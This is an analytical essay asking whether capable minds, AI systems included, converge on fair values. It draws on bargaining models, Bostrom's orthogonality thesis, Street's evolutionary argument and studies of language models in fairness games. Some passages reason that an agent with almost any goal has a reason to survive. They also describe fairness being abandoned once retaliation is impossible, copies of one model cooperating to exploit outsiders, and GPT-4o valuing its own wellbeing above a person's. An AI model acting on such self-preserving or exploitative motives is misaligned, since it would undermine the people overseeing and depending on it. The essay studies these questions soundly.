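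Another form of the convergence claim is that sufficiently intelligent minds will share values because they can work out what is right. *The Superwisdom Thesis* holds that full intelligence includes the ability to recognise objective value. *Value alignment without moral training* suggests that an AI system could derive moral conclusions if it knew enough about a situation and reasoned carefully about everyone's interests.

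The last form of the claim is that large language models already share values, and share more of them as they improve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Utility Engineering* after comparing the stated preferences of 23 models.

### The argument from cooperation

The argument from shared problems has the most theory behind it. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated players who each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Strategies that earned more became more common. Most populations ended with everyone demanding half, and equal division did even better when players met others with the same strategy more often than by chance.

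The economist Ken Binmore argued in *Natural Justice* (2005) that people who deal with each other repeatedly could settle on many stable arrangements, and that fairness norms evolved because they let people choose one without conflict. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's theory of *morality as cooperation* treats moral rules as solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. In 2019, Curry and two colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven cooperative behaviours and found that people almost always approved of them.

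Curry's list includes dividing a disputed resource, deferring to superiors, and respecting whoever had the resource first. All three can settle a dispute peacefully, but only the first involves sharing. Even if the theory is right, it predicts only that cooperating minds will have some rule for avoiding fights, not that the rule will be fair.

Fairness in particular is more likely when partners have similar power, expect to deal with each other again, and can leave or punish. The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how these conditions interact. Suppose A and B play it repeatedly, and after each round they meet again with probability q. If A defects, he earns 5 once. B then stops cooperating, and A earns x in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good for A if:

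q ≥ 2/(5 − x)

If B can only defect in return, x is 1, and A should cooperate when the chance of another round is at least 50%. If A can easily find other partners and x is 2.5, the chance has to be at least 80%. If A can earn 3 or more without B's cooperation, he has no selfish reason to cooperate when another round is less than certain. If B can punish A with a fine that lowers x to −1, a one-in-three chance is enough.

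### People, AI systems and copies of one model

These conditions hold only partly between people and AI systems, and they may not last. People currently decide whether to deploy, retrain or switch off a model, so the model is the weaker party. A system that could achieve its goals without human help would have a high x, and retaliation would matter less. The same reasoning applies to people, who have little selfish reason to treat a system fairly if it can neither leave nor retaliate.

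A person may deal with an AI model over a long period, but a model that keeps no memory between conversations can't recognise returning users. Its developer, however, sees a record of its behaviour and can retrain it. Retraining differs from the punishment in these theoretical models because it can change an agent's goals, whereas a fine gives an agent with fixed goals a reason to behave better.

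People may also apply different norms to AI systems than to one another. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 people. In the dictator game, participants judged eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when a language model chose them than when a human did, including every split that left the dictator with more. They seemed to object mainly when the model alone decided and nobody could counter its offer, perhaps because people expect more restraint from a party they cannot punish. These findings concern people's norms for AI systems and aren't evidence that AI systems share them.

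Copies of one model need fairness even less. If each copy knows that the other will choose as it does, the only possible outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma are 3 each and 1 each, so even selfish copies should cooperate. In the evolutionary models, this corresponds to an r of 1. Copies with the same impersonal goal, such as finishing a project, would have no conflict over who gets what. Neither kind of cooperation gives them a reason to treat anyone else fairly, and a group of copies that cooperates well might be better at exploiting outsiders.

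### Stable but unequal conventions

Even agents with equal power and repeated dealings can settle on an unfair division. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) shows how this can happen by chance. In its model, agents met in random pairs, and each demanded 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie.

| | Other demands 30 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 70 |
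|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Demand 50** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Demand 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each agent remembered what its recent opponents had demanded and usually chose the demand that would have earned it the most against them. Occasionally it chose at random.

When all the agents looked alike, the only stable norm was for everyone to demand half the pie. Some populations failed to reach it and remained in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, with agents demanding either 70% or 30%. Demanding 70% yields more than demanding 30% if more than three-sevenths of opponents demand 30%, and less if fewer do, so neither demand can take over. Switching to half does not help, because an agent that demands half gets nothing when its opponent demands 70%. Agents in one such population got about a quarter of a pie each, half of what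 they would have got by splitting equally.

The researchers then gave each agent a visible tag, dark or light, which had no effect on its abilities. Agents could now remember how each kind of opponent had behaved. In one run with 50 agents of each kind, after 225 periods, agents split equally within their own group, but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones and light agents accepted 30. No agent could gain by changing its demand alone, because a light agent that demanded half would get nothing and a dark agent that demanded half would get 20 less. In other runs the two groups divided equally, so the inequality came from chance events early on.

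Equality has an advantage in the very long run. Under an equal norm, an agent demands 30 only if more than 40% of the opponents it remembers demanded 70. Under the unequal norm, a dark agent lowers its demand to half once more than 29% of the light opponents it remembers demanded half. It therefore takes fewer random choices to upset the unequal norm. Axtell and colleagues report that if memories are long, populations are large and random choices are rare, a society will eventually spend most of its time at or near equality.

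But "eventually" can mean a very long time. Even with only ten agents of each kind, moves from a class system to equality were too rare to measure. A real society, or a group of AI agents, might never play enough rounds for the advantage to matter.

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor developed this line of work in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). She argues that visible social categories readily produce unequal conventions, and that a minority can be disadvantaged simply by its size. Its members meet the majority more often than the majority meets them, so they may learn sooner to make low demands, which avoid conflict.

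Light agents with a strong enough dislike of being behind would turn down 30, just as drivers with the same dislike would ignore unfair traffic lights, and enough of them could break the unequal norm. A defender of convergence could therefore reply that real people resist such conventions, but this reply assumes the aversion to inequity that the convergence argument was supposed to explain. The models also suggest a concern about AI, because "human" and "AI" are visible tags and the theory doesn't guarantee that the two groups would settle on equal terms.

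### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) makes the main objection to the idea that minds converge on the same values as they become more capable. His *orthogonality thesis*, in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. An agent could use this skill to pursue fairness or, just as well, to count the grains of sand on a beach.

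Bostrom thinks evolution makes some goals more predictable. An intelligent alien from a social species might well resent free riders or care about its reputation, because it would have evolved among others it depended on. An artificial mind need not care about these things for their own sake. He therefore accepts that values might converge among evolved social species, but denies that intelligence alone would make them converge.

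He also argues that very different agents may pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, an agent with almost any long-term aim has a reason to survive, so that it can keep working towards that aim. Fair behaviour could be useful in the same way when partners can retaliate. The Q-learners' refusals fit this description, since refusing low offers tended to bring better ones. But an agent that was fair only because fairness was useful would have no reason to stay fair once it could be unfair without retaliation.

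Bostrom describes one way a useful goal could become a final one. If others can inspect an agent's goals, it may miss good deals unless they trust it to keep its promises. It might then make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. This could lead quite different agents to share a value, but that value would be honouring agreements, including unequal ones.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not what developers are likely to build. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. *Attractor Basins* accepts that intelligence and goals can vary independently in the abstract, but argues that superintelligent systems descended from language models will inherit human values. This could be true even if capable minds have no general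 tendency to agree.

*The Superwisdom Thesis* avoids Bostrom's conclusion largely by using the word "intelligence" differently. If recognising objective value is part of intelligence, a brilliant planner that cares only about sand is not fully intelligent. But it could still be very powerful, which is what matters for predicting its behaviour. The argument in *Value alignment without moral training* has a similar gap, because an agent can understand exactly how a deal would hurt someone and use this knowledge to drive a harder bargain.

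### Bees, lions and moral truth

Charles Darwin doubted that intelligence would give every social animal the same morality. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive-bees and wrote that unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Their moral sense would lead them to do something we find appalling.

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) uses similar cases in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She asks what we would value if we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, or like social insects, which might value their own survival only when it helped the community. She concludes that our considered moral judgments would probably have been very different, because they build on tendencies that natural selection shaped. Copies of one model are in some ways closer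 to Street's insects than to people, since a copy may lose little if it shuts down while the others continue.

Street mainly argues against *moral realism*, the view that some things are good or right regardless of what anyone values. Realism could explain why capable minds would converge, because they would all be discovering the same facts. Street argues that realists have to say how those facts relate to evolution. If there is no relation, natural selection could have led us to the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. If ancestors who recognised moral truths left more offspring, realists have to explain why recognising them helped.

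She thinks a simpler explanation is that people who believed they should care for their children had more surviving children because they cared for them, whether or not the belief was true. This also explains the tendency to treat outsiders worse, which many people now reject and which is hard to explain as the perception of a moral truth.

A realist can reply that people correct their instincts by reasoning. Street answers that reasoning about values always starts from other values, which evolution also shaped. If so, two minds with different starting points could reason flawlessly and still disagree. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* similarly argues that if moral realism is false, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to end in the same place. It adds that if realism is true, the correct ethics may be so alien that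 people resist it or lack the motivation to follow it.

Bostrom's thesis does not depend on settling this dispute. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might plan very well but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them fully.

Street's argument leaves room for different minds to develop similar values because they face similar problems. She cites the widespread human judgment that we have reason to treat people well if they have treated us well, and explains it by the benefits of reciprocity. Other species that benefit from returning favours could arrive at something similar. The evolutionary part of her argument is also open to question. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* disputes whether the hypotheses that she and the philosopher Richard Joyce rely on are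 plausible.

Existing agreement among people is not strong evidence that their values will converge either. *Convergence and Compromise* acknowledges that people with very different outlooks value health, wealth and autonomy, and that many moral disputes are really about facts, but it expects only limited convergence. Bostrom's distinction between intermediate and final goals suggests one reason. Health and wealth are useful for almost any final goal, so people can agree on valuing them while having different final goals.

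### Language models in fairness games

Language models play bargaining games much more like people than a purely selfish program would, but their play varies from model to model. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated Fehr–Schmidt parameters for Gemma, a Google model. As a responder in the ultimatum game, Gemma accepted any positive offer, which suggests little dislike of being behind. Its estimated β was about 0.54, just above the level at which the formula predicts an equal split in the dictator game.

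The paper describes this as the reverse of the usual human pattern, but the contrast is probably weaker, since α was not reliably the larger parameter in the human studies that Nunnari and Pozzi pooled. Gemma's acceptance of very low offers is more unusual.

Other models punish unfairness severely. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a third-party punishment game to test 1,017 people and four models that are now old: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. An allocator divided 30 points with someone else. The participant, who had 10 points, could then spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the allocator's earnings to zero.

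All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more when the split was less equal, and less when punishing cost more. The models rarely punished a 15-15 split, but they punished a 16-14 split far more often, and about as often as a 20-10 split. The cost of punishing also affected the models' decisions less than it affected people's.

The sharp jump in punishment between a 15–15 split and a 16–14 split looks more like rule-following than dislike of inequality. Punishing a 16–14 split leaves the allocator with nothing and the recipient with 14 points, so the gap between them grows from 2 points to 14. The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares the participant's own payoff with each of theirs, and an allocator with 16 points is only slightly further ahead of her than one with 15. The formula therefore doesn't explain the jump, but a rule of punishing any unequal division would.

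Asking participants to report their emotions before they decided also increased punishment, and the increase was larger for three of the models than for people. A preference that changes this much with an extra question may be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used much the same game with five models and found that several punished at roughly human rates, so the severe punishment in the other study may depend on the models or the procedure.

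Models may also have learned about these games from published research. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested them in the ultimatum game after prompts meant to induce emotions. Most rejected unfair offers more often after prompts for sadness or disgust, as people have done in experiments. The paper acknowledges that this may be because the game and its results appear often in training data. A model trained on hundreds of descriptions of the game can reproduce the typical human answer without valuing fairness.

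More varied games reduce this problem. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated how much weight models gave to their own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, once from 15 standard preference tests and again from play in three social dilemmas. It also estimated how far ahead a model planned and how often it chose inconsistently, so that poor planning would not look like selfishness.

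Preferences measured in the standard tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the dilemmas. Estimates from one dilemma did help predict play in the others, which suggests that some of the models' tendencies carry over between dilemmas. But a dictator-game result like Gemma's is a poor guide to how a model will share a common resource.

### How similar are models' preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues looked for shared values more broadly. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers. The probability of preferring x to y is:

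P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts the gap in utility into a probability. If x has a utility of 1, y has a utility of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should prefer x about 84% of the time.

This method fitted the preferences of more capable models better, and those preferences contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The utilities of more capable models were also more similar, including across model families. Mazeika and colleagues call this *utility convergence*.

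Minds can have similar values that are unfair. The same study found that GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that the model valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If several models shared preferences like these, they would have converged on values most people would reject.

Later work has raised doubts about how much such answers reveal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking predicted about 94% of held-out choices across seven newer models, but reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) changed one morally relevant property of a statement in steps, making the outcome better or worse. A coherent model should choose the statement more often each time the outcome improves. Results from 100 such series cast doubt on the coherence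 of the models' values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers and had each model start on the task it chose. Two models' rankings of question types typically had a correlation of about 0.79. Most models ranked explaining concepts high and making ethical judgments low. The models agreed less about longer professional tasks, the kind they would do as agents. Correlations there were only about 0.5 to 0.6, and for some pairs they were near zero or slightly negative. None of these preferences concerns how to divide something with a partner.

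### Shared text and common descent

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from training on overlapping data. If so, it resembles common descent more than convergent evolution, because two models can learn the same view of a 70–30 split from the same websites and books.

Counting models can therefore exaggerate the evidence, just as counting species can. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a group of n correlated ones is worth, where ρ is the average correlation between them:

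n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If shared sources gave models' values a correlation of 0.8, 20 models would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. At that correlation, testing another ten models of the same kind would add almost no evidence. The 0.8 is an assumption, since nobody knows how much of the similarity comes from shared sources.

Models can also become alike in ways that animals mostly cannot. A developer can train a new model on an older model's output, which passes traits between lineages that have already separated. Different companies also use similar methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues cite researchers who argue that training on human feedback rewards consensus answers and penalises diversity.

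Similar training text could also explain why more capable models are more alike. A better model captures the patterns in its training text more accurately, so two good models trained on similar text should resemble each other more than two poor ones. The result does not show that capability would make models more alike if they had learned from different text.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that some shared preferences are hard to trace to training. For example, models avoid real-estate tasks, though developers probably didn't train them to. This is a fair point against deliberate training, but the preferences could still come from the text models learn from, because models can pick up attitudes that nobody meant to teach them.

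The comparison with descent has limits. A genome passes from parent to offspring, whereas training text contains many conflicting views about fairness, and something has to determine which ones a model adopts. Human writing may also record convergence between societies that developed similar norms separately. A model that learned those norms from the text would reflect that convergence but would not be another independent case of it.

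Shared text is more useful for predicting how these particular systems will behave. Bostrom lists inheritance from a human template as one way to predict an artificial mind's motives, but warns that the inherited values could become corrupted. He had simulated human brains in mind, but the idea also applies, more loosely, to models trained on human text. Even if these models inherit a tendency to share equally, that wouldn't show how a system trained without human data would behave.

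### Training models in social dilemmas

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train language models in social dilemmas. Tennant and colleagues had a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes their reward as the game payoff plus a weighted score for how moral each action was. With the payoffs from the first section, for example, a moral penalty of more than 2 for defecting against a cooperator would make cooperation the better reply.

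Tennant and colleagues tried several moral frameworks, some based on rules and some on total welfare. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that the trained behaviour carried over to similar games, but that the tests were too much like the training to show how general the effect was. A model that learned to cooperate in one two-by-two payoff table may treat another as the same problem, so cooperating in both would not show that it would share fairly in a contract negotiation.

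Even if the training generalises, these models also provide little evidence of convergence, because the designers wrote the moral score into the reward, as Hughes and colleagues did with inequity aversion. The models had also already learned from human text before playing the games.

Different training data can also give the same model opposite preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, to make GPT-4o either selfish or moral. The moral version followed the theory Alger describes, in which a person partly considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Abels and colleagues changed models' priorities with instructions alone, by assigning them 24 different personas, and the models' choices in the games broadly reflected the intended differences. Developers can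 change these values easily without making the model more or less capable, which fits Bostrom's thesis better than the idea that capability determines values.

### What a real test needs

A test of convergence would have to start with learners trained without human data. Researchers could train several populations separately, using different learning methods and network designs, and see whether they acquire similar preferences. Each population would count as one origin, however many agents it contained.

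| What the test needs | What it would help rule out | Where existing work falls short |
|---|---|---|
| No human text or examples | Copying human norms | Language models start from human writing |
| Different payoffs, power and chances to leave | A result specific to one game | Zheng and colleagues always made half the middle offer |
| Different learning methods and architectures | A quirk of one algorithm | Most of the fair-split results come from Q-learning |
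| Preference tests outside training | A bargaining tactic or habit | Researchers have mostly measured play in the training game |

The environments should include some in which equality has no special advantage. For example, an even split might not be on offer, or one agent could have a good alternative if talks fail. If learners divided things equally only when both sides could punish, this would support the cooperation argument but not a general tendency towards fairness. There is some reason to expect the results to depend on the environment, since Cleanup and Harvest produced different evolved rewards.

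After training, researchers could test these agents with the same one-shot ultimatum and impunity games they would use on a Q-learner, to see whether the agents prefer fairness, use it as a bargaining tactic or act out of habit.

A weaker version of the test could use language models. Researchers could train otherwise similar models on text from societies or periods with different ideas about fairness, then see whether the models' judgments about fairness became more alike as the models grew more capable. If they did, capability would be a more plausible cause than shared text. Separating the text cleanly would be hard, though, because ideas about fairness appear in stories, court records and instructions for children's games as well as in books about ethics.
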